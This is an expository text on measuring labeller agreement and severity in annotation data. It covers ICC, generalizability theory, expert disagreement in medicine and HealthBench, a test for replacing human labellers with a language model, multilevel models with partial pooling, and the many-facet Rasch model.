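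The absolute version, usually called absolute agreement, is the right one when a rating will be compared with a fixed threshold or with a rating from another panel. Suppose a company removes comments rated 4 or higher. Using A's ratings, it would remove all four comments; using C's, three; and using B's, only one. The ranking version, usually called consistency, is the right one when a single panel rates several answers and the team keeps the best.

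In *DECT-based stratification of nonocclusive mesenteric ischemia using bowel-wall iodine concentration* (Roussel, Julien and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists measured iodine in the bowel wall on scans of 31 patients. The ICC was 0.52 for absolute agreement and 0.62 for consistency. Taken at face value, the gap implies that stable differences between the radiologists made up 1 − 0.52/0.62, or about 16%, of the variance. The confidence intervals of the two ICCs overlap, so that share is very uncertain.

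The measures treat the parts of a label as follows:

| Measure | Severity | Labeller-by-item difference and occasion variation | Error that all labellers share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa and alpha | Error | Error | Not counted as error |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Error | Error | Not counted as error |
| ICC, consistency | Ignored | Error | Not counted as error |

### The Spearman–Brown formula

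The reliability of an average follows from the reliability of one label, *R*₁, and the number of labellers, *k*:

*R*ₖ = *k* *R*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *R*₁)

With *k* = 3, the formula again gives 0.57 for *R*₁ = 0.31, and it gives 0.67 for *R*₁ = 0.40. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 in the worked example would take nine labellers if the level of the scores matters and six if only the ranking of the items matters. In the delusion study, the ICC was 0.820 for one rater and 0.948 for the mean of four. These values fit the formula but don't test it, because the usual calculation of the ICC for an average makes the same assumptions.

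The formula assumes that labellers are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. One of the four raters in the delusion study was not quite interchangeable with the rest. That rater's average stage was 2.47, against 2.09 to 2.21 for the others. Their weighted kappa with each colleague was about 0.69, while the other three had kappas of 0.91 to 0.95 with each other. The study used the median of the four ratings, which a single high rater hardly affects.

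Dependent errors do more damage. Suppose that a quarter of the item variance in the worked example comes from mistakes that every labeller makes on the same comments, such as missing sarcasm, and that these mistakes are unrelated to how harmful the comments are. The labellers would agree exactly as much as before, so the formula would give the same figures. The share of variance that reflects true harmfulness would be a quarter lower:

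| Labellers | Reliability by the formula | Share that reflects true values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.75 |

More labellers bring the average closer to what the whole pool would say, including what the whole pool gets wrong.

### Generalizability theory

The ICC calculation above separates one source of error, the labeller, from the remainder. Real ratings often have several sources, such as the day, the wording of the instructions and the choice of items. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates a separate variance for each source and for their combinations. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts this with classical test theory, which puts all error into a single term.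 Analysts can use the variances to calculate how reliable a different design would be, such as one with twice as many labellers and half as many items.

They must first choose what they want to measure. In the worked example it was the comment. When developers compare models, it is the model, and differences between items become a possible source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) writes the score that judge *j* gives to system *s* on item *i* in run *r* as an overall mean plus terms for the system, the item, the judge, each pair of these, all three together and the run. If every system faces the same items and judges, the error in comparing two systems' averages depends on this sum:

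σ²(*si*)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(*sj*)/*n*ⱼ + σ²(*sij*)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²(*run*)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

Here each *n* is the number of items, judges or runs. A judge's general severity does not appear, because it affects all systems equally. The second term is a judge's liking for a particular system, which can be reduced only by adding judges, not items. Separating the run term from the three-way term requires repeated runs.

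The theory can measure a source of error only if that source varies in the data. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies this to a common setup in which one language model marks many responses against a list of yes/no criteria. Teams sometimes report KR-20, a coefficient of how consistent the criteria are with one another, as the judge's reliability. In one case the coefficient was 0.52, but a judge that made no errors would have produced the same value, because it depended mostly on the set of responses. With only one judge, the judge's errors are mixed into the variances for responses and criteria, and no later calculation can separate them.

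Deliberately varying a source of error, as the experiment with five screen layouts did, can make part of a shared error measurable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise treats prompts, temperature settings and the choice of model as sources of error to vary and estimate. This method can't detect an error common to every version that the team tries.

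### Disagreement among medical experts

Hiring experts is the usual remedy for unreliable labels, and medicine has tested it most thoroughly. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 practising pathologists each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240. The reference was the diagnosis that three internationally known specialists settled on after discussion. Overall, 75.3% of the 6,900 diagnoses matched it:

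| Reference diagnosis | Matched | More serious than reference | Less serious than reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells, not cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | – | 4% |

The overall figure is probably too low for everyday practice. Elmore and colleagues included extra cases of atypia and carcinoma in situ, and AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* reports their caution that the slides were relatively hard. Participants also saw only one slide per case and received no standard definitions. The 48% for atypia is harder to discount because it covers a single category, so it does not depend on how many such cases were in the set.

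Some of this disagreement arises because individual experts are inconsistent. In a later study, cited in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), pathologists who saw the same atypia slide twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In other tasks, experts have stable standards that differ from one another. In *Image Quality of 1.5 T MRI Using Dual‐Type Deep Learning Reconstruction*, repeat readings of scan quality by the same reader matched exactly in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature, while readings by two different readers matched in only 31% to 68%.

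How well experts agree also depends on what they judge. In *A scoring model for differentiating gastric calcifying fibrous tumors*, two readers measured tissue density on CT scans and reached ICCs of 0.89 to 0.93. In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score*, three radiologists scored the severity of pneumonia on 85 chest X-rays and reached a kappa of only 0.48. The two experienced radiologists agreed somewhat more with each other (0.56) than with the trainee (0.43 and 0.45), but chance could explain the difference.

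### Physicians who grade language models

In HealthBench, a dataset OpenAI released in 2025, physicians decide whether a model's answer to a health question meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians deciding at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Their chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.38.

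Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the decisions, and discarding the votes of seven physicians with unusual records changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as disagreement over particular cases plus inconsistency.

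This interpretation overstates the disagreement because the model has no term for the case. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, that difference also goes into the remainder. The published figures allow a rough correction. For a yes/no decision, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement of all kinds is therefore about 61% of the variance, and the other 39% comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree. The criterion accounts for 16 of those 39 points, so about 23 points of the 81.8% remainder are real differences between cases.

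Even after this correction, labeller-by-item differences and occasion variation are far larger than severity. The data can't separate labeller-by-item differences from occasion variation, because no physician judged a case twice. Part of the disagreement looks avoidable. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2% of cases with neither problem.

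Differences in severity between raters were much more prominent when experts rated broader qualities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot answers on eight five-point scales. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and some psychiatrists rated consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one prioritised safety, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

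Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor a larger pool can resolve such disagreement. A larger pool would still estimate the profession's average view more precisely, but that average might match no psychiatrist's actual approach. The ICCs may also be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, as with the four models in the delusion study. Similar quality can't explain the gap of 1.69 points, but three raters are too few to show much about how psychiatrists differ in general.

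### Expertise and agreement

Specialists might produce better labels than other people even if they disagree among themselves. Elmore and colleagues' study allows a comparison on the same slides. Before their discussion, the three specialists individually matched the final reference 90.3% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia, compared with 75.3% and 48% for the practising pathologists. However, this comparison favours the specialists because they helped to set the reference. They had agreed unanimously on only 180 of the 240 cases. On 17 of the other 60, their eventual consensus differed from the practising pathologists' most common diagnosis, and the study has no outside evidence of which was right.

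The same difficulty arises when developers check crowd workers against an expert key. If one crowd label has a reliability of 0.31 and one expert label has 0.57, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the average of three crowd labels can replace the expert's label. But the crowd workers' errors must be independent, and they must judge the same quality as the expert. If untrained people share a misconception about a symptom, hiring more of them will not correct it. Experts also differ in how well they apply a key. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), nine clinicians sorted the same 576 replies by the belief each expressed, and their agreement with the key ranged from 66.0% to 97.6%.

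Training and discussion can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 breast pathology experts whether ten difficult biopsies showed atypia. Agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2% after two meetings, although only nine to eleven of the experts judged each biopsy the second time. On one biopsy, the experts first voted 10 to 3 that there was atypia, then 6 to 3 that there was not. If the question has a right answer, one of those majorities was wrong. Later tests could not settle which, because the study included only patients whose follow-up results were benign.

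Labels given after such a meeting are also no longer independent. If one persuasive colleague convinces the rest, nine matching labels may contain little more information than one, and the Spearman–Brown formula would greatly overstate the reliability of their average. A panel whose members learned from the same textbook has the same problem to a lesser degree. Evidence of accuracy has to come from outside the panel, such as from a later outcome, a laboratory test or experts trained in a different tradition.

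### The AltRA-Test for replacing a human labeller

A developer who considers replacing people with a language model often has no such evidence, only several human labels per item. An earlier method, the Alt-Test, leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person did. It needs the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues, in *ALTRA-TEST* (November 2026), propose a version for sparse designs, which works as follows:

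1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Add a small allowance to the change in alpha. With three labels, it is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

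On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, human alpha was 0.60, so the allowed drop was 0.04 and a model had to keep alpha reliably above 0.56. Including labels from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered alpha to 0.54, which is too low even before accounting for chance.

In simulations with known true labels and 100 items, 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed the test, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate models did. On 20 real datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one dataset of reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90 and the best model lowered it to 0.61. On one image dataset with separate reference labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and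 none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Because the test never uses labellers' identities, it works on sparse data, but it can compare the model only with a typical member of the pool. Differences in severity between labellers lower alpha, which widens the allowance and makes the test easier to pass. A model that labels at random can pass once human alpha falls below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The test resamples items but not labellers, so its margin of error does not reflect how labels might differ with another pool.

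A model can also pass with the whole pool of labellers but fail with a group within it. On DICES 350, a dataset of chatbot safety conversations, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx labellers. A failure in one group can result from too little data as well as from real disagreement, and alpha among the human labellers on this dataset was only 0.20.

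In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's labels raised alpha above the human level. The model may have made fewer careless errors than people do, or it may have consistently given the most popular answer. If the popular answer is wrong, a model that repeats it will pass the test more easily than one that gives the right answer.

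## Multilevel models with a term for each labeller

A multilevel model is a regression with a random effect for each item and each labeller. If a dataset records who gave each label, the model can estimate how severe each labeller is, how much severity varies across the pool, and how much of that variation is associated with characteristics such as age. It also works on sparse designs, where each labeller labels only some of the items. The row and column averages used in the earlier worked example would confuse a labeller's severity with the nastiness of the comments they were given.

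### Adding the terms one at a time

The simplest description of a set of ratings is one average plus a remainder. In the worked example with three labellers and four comments, the average was 4, so this description predicts a 4 for every rating. An item term lets the comments differ, and a labeller term lets the people differ:

label(*i*, *j*) = average + item(*j*) + labeller(*i*) + remainder(*i*, *j*)

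So far this is only the subtraction from the worked example. The model becomes multilevel with an assumption about where the terms come from:

item(*j*) ~ Normal(0, σ²ᵢₜₑₘ)

labeller(*i*) ~ Normal(0, σ²ₗ)

remainder(*i*, *j*) ~ Normal(0, σ²ᵣ)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". The software estimates the three variances, which in the worked example were 0.89, 0.67 and 1.33.

A labeller variance is easier to interpret as a standard deviation (SD), which is its square root. A variance of 0.67 gives an SD of 0.82, so about two thirds of labellers should be within 0.82 points of the average on the seven-point scale. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), labellers judged how far answers to health questions matched official guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The labeller variance was 0.00151, an SD of about 0.04. Labellers accounted for 1.14% of the total variance, and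 differences between questions for about 34%. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Labellers accounted for 29.1% of the variance, labeller-by-item differences for 22.9%, and items for only 7.3%. The 29.1% is very uncertain because there were only three labellers, but the two studies still differ too much to support any general figure for labeller variance.

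### Yes/no labels and ordered labels

For yes/no labels, the average, the item term and the labeller term add up on the logit scale, as described earlier. The remainder no longer appears as a term because the sum gives a probability, and the label itself is then a matter of chance. To interpret a labeller SD, start from the probability for a typical labeller, convert it to a logit, add and subtract the SD, and convert back. About two thirds of labellers should fall within the resulting range:

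| Labeller SD (logits) | Range if a typical labeller marks the item 10% of the time | Range if a typical labeller marks it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 8% to 13% | 42% to 58% |
| 1.00 | 4% to 23% | 27% to 73% |
| 1.50 | 2% to 33% | 18% to 82% |

The average probability across all labellers differs from the typical labeller's. With an SD of 1.50 and a typical probability of 10%, the average is about 17%, because severe labellers' probabilities can be far above 10%, while lenient labellers' can't be far below it.

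Ratings such as "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" have an order but no fixed distances between them. An ordinal model assumes a continuous score behind each rating and estimates the thresholds at which one category gives way to the next:

P(label is in category *k* or lower) = Φ(threshold *k* − item(*j*) − labeller(*i*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the probit model of Chew and colleagues. A severe labeller's score is higher on every item, so it crosses every threshold sooner.

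Homan, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, fitted this model to 101,286 ratings of whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The ratings came from 252 people in the United States and India and covered 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke the chatbot. An earlier version of the paper, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), reports the exponentials of the fitted SDs. Taking logs gives SDs of 0.85 for labellers and 0.89 for conversations, relative to a residual SD of 1. Labellers therefore account for about 28% of the variance and conversations for about 32%. A typical labeller would call a typical conversation unsafe 17% of the time. For the same conversation, the figure would be 45% for a labeller one SD more inclined to call conversations unsafe and 4% for a labeller one SD less inclined.

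Many analysts skip the thresholds and treat a five-point rating as an ordinary number. This may make little difference when comparing predictors. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed one dataset of offensiveness ratings both ways, and the two sets of standardised estimates correlated above 0.91.

### What a small labeller SD shows

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used a labeller term to check whether their main result depended on who did the labelling. Sixteen volunteers read reports on AI models and scored, from 0 to 3, how much detail each report gave about evaluations in seven categories, such as bias and environmental impact. Developers' own reports scored much lower than other people's evaluations of the same kind of model. Two volunteers independently made 390 of the judgements and gave the same score in 85.4% of cases.

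The researchers then added a term for each volunteer and a term for each item that two people had scored. For sensitive content, such as hate speech, the item SD was 1.50 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.98) and the labeller SD was 0.31 (0.02 to 0.84). A shift of one SD moves an even chance to 82% for items and 58% for labellers (see the table above). The gap between developers and outsiders remained in every category, so harsh or lenient volunteers probably don't explain it.

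Reuel and colleagues also conclude that much of the disagreement between volunteers was specific to items, but the item SD doesn't show this. The item term is the same for both people who score a report, so a large item SD makes their scores more alike. Disagreement over particular reports goes into the remainder. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* makes the same mistaken inference from its large question variance.

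### Partial pooling

Suppose a labeller's ratings average one point above what the item terms predict. That could easily be chance if she has rated four comments, but probably isn't if she has rated 40. A multilevel model allows for this by pulling each labeller's estimate towards the average, which is known as partial pooling or shrinkage.

The formula comes from combining two pieces of information. The first is the labeller's observed shift, *d*, which is her average departure from the predictions over *n* labels. Its error variance is σ²ᵣ/*n*. The second is the pool. Before seeing any of her labels, the best guess for her severity is 0, and the variance of that guess is σ²ₗ. Weighting each piece by the inverse of its variance gives:

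estimate = (*d* × *n*/σ²ᵣ + 0 × 1/σ²ₗ) / (*n*/σ²ᵣ + 1/σ²ₗ) = *d* × σ²ₗ / (σ²ₗ + σ²ᵣ/*n*)

With the variances from the worked example, an observed shift of +1 shrinks to 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.33/4) = 0.67 for a labeller with four labels, and to 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.33/40) = 0.95 for one with 40. The multiplier applied to the observed shift is the reliability of the labeller's average, and it follows the Spearman–Brown formula with the number of labels in place of the number of labellers. This derivation treats the item terms as known, but software estimates everything together, which adds some uncertainty.

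The two alternatives are no pooling, which takes each labeller's observed shift at face value, and complete pooling, which assumes that all labellers are equally severe. The table gives the estimate for an observed shift of +1 and, in brackets, the typical error of each method across the pool:

| Labels from the labeller | No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 (1.15) | +0.33 (0.67) | 0 (0.82) |
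| 4 | +1.00 (0.58) | +0.67 (0.47) | 0 (0.82) |
| 40 | +1.00 (0.18) | +0.95 (0.18) | 0 (0.82) |

If each labeller had given only one label, it would be better to ignore the differences between labellers than to estimate each labeller's effect from that label alone. Pooling hardly matters once each labeller has given 40. In a crowd-labelled dataset where some people label five items and others 500, partial pooling adjusts each person's estimate according to how many labels they gave.

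The shrunken estimates vary less than the true labeller effects. With four labels per labeller, the variance of the estimates would be about 0.44 when the true labeller variance is 0.67, so analysts should report the model's fitted variance instead of the variance of the estimates.

### When shrinkage misleads

Shrinkage reduces the average error over the whole pool, but it can produce a consistent error for a minority. Suppose five of 100 labellers share a background that leads them to rate comments two points higher than the pool does, and each has labelled four comments. The model would shrink each of the five to about +1.33. Averaging their estimates doesn't remove the error, because all five are too low. Their 20 labels together give an estimated group shift of +2, with a standard error of only about 0.26. The model doesn't use this combined evidence because it has no information that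 the five belong together. It shrinks their estimates as it would those of five unrelated labellers who happened to get high averages, for whom +1.33 would be the right estimate.

A group term fixes most of the problem if the analyst knows who belongs to the group. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) built such a model in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*. A labeller's expected bias is the sum of an overall average, an effect for each demographic group they belong to, and an individual part. The model pulls the estimate for a person with few labels towards what is usual for their groups instead of towards the whole pool. They had found that native English speakers marked 16.9% of a set of Wikipedia comments as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. But if a minority shares a view and not an age, gender or language, the estimates for its members would still shrink towards everyone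 else's, and the estimate for a group member who doesn't share the group's usual view would shrink towards the wrong average.

### Labellers who react differently to one kind of item

A labeller term moves all of a person's ratings by the same amount. A random slope lets the size of the move depend on a feature of the item:

label(*i*, *j*) = average + item(*j*) + labeller(*i*) + (common slope + slope(*i*)) × feature(*j*) + remainder(*i*, *j*)

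If the feature is 1 for comments that mock a religion and 0 for the rest, slope(*i*) is how much more or less strongly labeller *i* reacts to such mockery than other people do. In the worked example, B's leftovers on the four items were −1, +1, −1 and +1. If items 2 and 4 had mocked a religion and the others had not, a model with a random slope could attribute that pattern to B's stronger reaction to religious mockery. A random slope can therefore identify part of the labeller-by-item difference without anyone labelling the same item twice. Each person must label several items of each kind, and the model shrinks the slopes as it does severity.

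Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to safety ratings of conversations that an expert had graded from benign to extreme. In the 2023 version of their paper, going from benign to extreme raised the underlying score (higher means less safe) by about 0.6 for a typical labeller, with an SD of about 0.2 across labellers. Nearly everyone rated extreme conversations as less safe, but the increase was several times as large for some labellers as for others. Letting the effect of severity vary by labeller improved the model's predictive score by about 39. Letting the effects of race and ethnicity vary with gender, age, education and severity improved it by only about 6.

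Group averages can also hide differences on particular items. In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Of the 23 Black labellers who rated it, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White labellers. Across all conversations, the model showed no clear difference between the two groups. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration and few people rated it, so it can't show how common such gaps are. A model with a separate slope for race in each conversation could estimate that. Homan and colleagues describe such a model but did not fit it.

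### How much demographics explain

To include a characteristic such as age, the analyst splits the labeller term in two:

labeller(*i*) = effect × characteristic(*i*) + individual part(*i*)

If the characteristic explains much of why labellers differ, the variance of the individual part should be well below the original labeller variance. Leaving out the individual part makes the evidence for the effects of characteristics look far stronger than it is. Maurer and colleagues list three earlier regression studies of labeller characteristics, all of which left out the individual part.

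They reran one of the three, an analysis of POPQUORN, in which 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. With a term for each comment only, 14 of the 16 differences in gender, race, age and education were statistically significant. With a term for each labeller as well, none were. The estimates themselves hardly changed:

| Group | Difference (standard error), comment term only | Difference (standard error), comment and labeller terms |
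|---|---|---|
| Age 25–29 | −0.30 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.16) |
| Age 60–64 | +0.20 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.18) |
| Black or African American | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |

The standard errors grew about 3.6-fold because each person gave about 50 ratings but has only one age. The first model treated those ratings as if they came from 50 different people. The design-effect formula for interviewers gives a correlation of about 0.24 between ratings by the same person for an increase of this size. That is more than ten times the typical figure for survey interviewers.

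POPQUORN has too few labellers, 262 people in ten age groups, for this result to rule out an effect of age. The interval for people aged 25 to 29 runs from about zero to −0.6 points, and a difference of 0.6 points would be large on a five-point scale.

Maurer and colleagues then fitted larger models to POPQUORN and three other datasets of harmful language. Each model had hundreds of predictors, made up of linguistic features, labeller characteristics and their combinations. They reduced these to a short list by using a horseshoe prior, which pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero, and keeping only effects whose 90% intervals excluded zero.

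| Dataset | Data analysed | Labeller characteristics that survived on their own |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 labellers, 13,036 ratings | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 labellers, 17,693 ratings | None |
| D3CODE | 4,309 labellers, 139,379 ratings, in two halves | How much a person values protecting others from harm (both halves) |
| CTDP | Three subsets, about 16% of 221,087 ratings | Whether the person was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they wanted it removed (all three subsets) |

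The two CTDP characteristics are opinions about the comment itself, so asking labellers for them is close to asking for the rating again. The other effects that remained were mostly those of wording, such as slurs and negative words, and of combinations of wording with labeller characteristics. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older labellers' ratings more than younger labellers' ratings.

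These combinations need more caution than the published intervals suggest. If individuals differ in how they react to hateful words, the precision of a comparison between old and young people's reactions depends on the number of people, just as it does when comparing their average ratings. A model needs a random slope for hateful words to account for this, but Maurer and colleagues left random slopes out, partly because their models already took four to twelve days each to run. In the safety ratings, Indigenous labellers reacted more strongly than White labellers to the severity of a conversation, and the interval for that difference became about a quarter wider once the model included individual slopes. In D3CODE, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both random halves of the labellers.

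The chatbot study has fewer people than the largest of these datasets, but 60 to 104 of them rated each conversation, so it measures individuals well. In its model with demographics but no combinations of them, the labeller SD was still 0.90, so two random people from the same demographic group would typically differ by about 0.86 on the underlying score. Women were 0.22 more severe than men, though the interval just includes zero. South Asian labellers were 1.12 more severe than White labellers, and East Asian labellers were 0.64 less severe. Most of the South Asian labellers lived in India, so their greater severity could equally reflect a difference between countries.

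The published group sizes and coefficients suggest that race and ethnicity account for roughly a quarter of the stable differences between labellers, and that the other characteristics add little. The labeller SD was 0.85 without demographics, 0.90 with them and 0.81 with combinations of them, which would suggest an even smaller share. But this comparison isn't fair, as the first model seems to have used more ratings than the other two, probably because 44 people did not report their race. Either way, most of the variation in severity is between people within the same group.

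Homan and colleagues emphasise effects that appear only in combinations of characteristics, but the evidence for these is uneven. East Asian women were less likely to call conversations unsafe than their race and gender separately would predict, by 0.78 (95% interval 0.13 to 1.46). The estimate for South Asian women was 0.50 in the opposite direction (−0.07 to 1.08). Only ten labellers were Indigenous, and the finding that the less educated among them were especially severe has an odds ratio of 3.12 (0.79 to 15.71).

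### Assumptions and the choice of prior

The model assumes that labellers' severity follows a bell curve, which may not be true of a given pool. If half the labellers take "harmful" to include mockery and the other half do not, severity has two peaks, and the model shrinks both camps towards a middle position that nobody holds. A single careless person who marks everything as harmful inflates the labeller variance, so the model shrinks everyone else too little. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's *t*, handles outliers better but does not solve the problem of two camps. A plot of the estimates for people who gave many labels can reveal either problem. Estimates for people with few labels are so close to the average that they would look like one cluster even if there were two camps.

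The model also assumes that labellers' severity is unrelated to the features of the items they receive, which random assignment ensures. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, Hindu labellers happened to receive more comments with slang and misspellings and tended to rate them as not hateful. Maurer and colleagues treat the resulting effect as an artefact of which comments the labellers received.

Data from only a few labellers provide little information about how much labellers vary in general. In the worked example, the 95% interval for the labeller SD runs from 0 to about 6 points, although an SD of 6 is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. Methods that use only these data can also estimate the SD as exactly zero, which amounts to complete pooling even if the labellers differ.

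Bayesian models avoid both extremes by starting from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for the SD. Reuel and colleagues used half-normal priors for the SDs in their main model, which make small values the most plausible and very large ones unlikely. Homan and colleagues used their software's default, Student's *t* distribution with a scale of 2.5, which allows much larger values. The default does no harm with 252 labellers, but with three or four, the choice of prior can determine the estimate. A prior's width also depends on the scale of the outcome. A prior with a scale of 2.5 is wide on the logit scale, where an SD of 2.5 means that a labeller one SD above average has a 92% chance of giving a label that the average labeller gives half the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same prior would rule out most realistic differences between people. An analyst with a small panel can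 fit the model under several priors. If the labeller SD changes substantially between them, the panel is too small to estimate it.

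## Labeller severity on a common scale

Labelling teams often ask several questions about each comment. Labellers will say that a comment is disrespectful much more readily than that it calls for genocide, so their answers depend on the question as well as on the comment and their own standards. The many-facet Rasch model estimates all three effects on one scale. Georg Rasch's original model was for tests, and in it the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In the late 1980s John Linacre added a term for the judge, for exams marked by people.

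### The model and a worked example

The model gives the log-odds that a labeller chooses category *k* and not the category just below it:

ln( *P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁ ) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

Here *θ* is the item's score (how hateful the comment is), *δ* is the difficulty of the question, *α* is the severity of the labeller and *τ*ₖ is the threshold for category *k*. Severity is subtracted, so in this section a severe labeller needs stronger content to call a comment hateful and gives lower hate ratings. This reverses the meaning in the opening example, where the severe person marked more of the 100 comments.

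Suppose a comment has a score of 1. The question is whether it is insulting, with a difficulty of 0.5, and the options are "disagree", "neither" and "agree", with thresholds of −1 and +1. For a lenient labeller with a severity of −1, the log-odds of "neither" over "disagree" are 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, and those of "agree" over "neither" are 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. For a severe labeller with a severity of +1, the same sums give 0.5 and −1.5. Converted to probabilities:

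| Labeller | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (severity −1) | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| Severe (severity +1) | 33% | 55% | 12% |

The lenient labeller will most likely agree that the comment is insulting, and the severe one will most likely choose "neither", although neither labeller has made a mistake.

To adjust for who did the rating, the software runs the same calculation backwards. It finds the comment score at which the ratings expected from these particular labellers have the same total as the ratings they gave. If a single labeller has answered "neither" to the question above, that score is *δ* + *α*, which is −0.5 for the lenient labeller and 1.5 for the severe one. A simple average would treat the two answers as equal.

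### Why labellers must share items

The adjustment requires an estimate of each labeller's severity, but analysts can estimate only the difference *θ* − *α* from the ratings. In a nested design, where Ana shares no comments with anyone, adding 1 to her severity and 1 to the score of each of her comments leaves every probability unchanged. If Ben also labels some of Ana's comments, adding 1 to their scores changes the probabilities of his ratings unless his severity also rises by 1. Once a chain of shared comments connects all labellers, the probabilities stay the same only if all severities and scores shift by the same amount, so analysts fix the scale's zero point to rule out such shifts.

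Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, designed the Measuring Hate Speech corpus around this requirement. The corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, which 11,143 crowd workers in the United States labelled in 2019. Each worker labelled 26 comments, answering ten questions about each but skipping most of the questions if the comment was not about an identity group. Twenty of the comments were ordinary ones, each labelled by about four workers. The other six came from a small reference set chosen to range from supportive speech to calls for genocide. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), between 500 and 1,200 workers rated each reference comment, and the shared comments linked all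 workers in a single network.

The difficulties of the ten questions came out in a plausible order. The lowest was −2.62, for whether the comment's sentiment was negative. Insult was at −0.94, dehumanisation at 0.61, a call for violence at 2.22 and a call for genocide at 3.11. The estimated reliability was 0.94 for both the comments' scores and the workers' severities. Both figures are probably too high, because the model treats one person's ten answers about a comment as independent, when someone who misreads the comment may answer all ten questions wrongly. The model also estimates each worker's severity as a fixed effect, without the partial pooling of a multilevel model.

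### Labeller fit

Kennedy and colleagues argue that labellers in such a study need not agree with one another. Two people of very different severity should give different ratings, and the model expects them to. What it requires is that each person apply their own standard consistently. The usual check is a statistic called infit, calculated for each labeller over all their ratings:

infit = sum of (actual rating − expected rating)² / sum of the variances the model expects

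Infit has an expected value of 1. If the three answers in the worked example are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the lenient labeller's expected rating is 1.57, with a variance of 0.30. The squared gap between their actual and expected rating is 0.6 times that variance if they answer "agree", and about eight times if they answer "disagree". Many unexpected answers like the second push infit well above 1, and a labeller who gives nearly the same answer to everything can have an infit well below 1.

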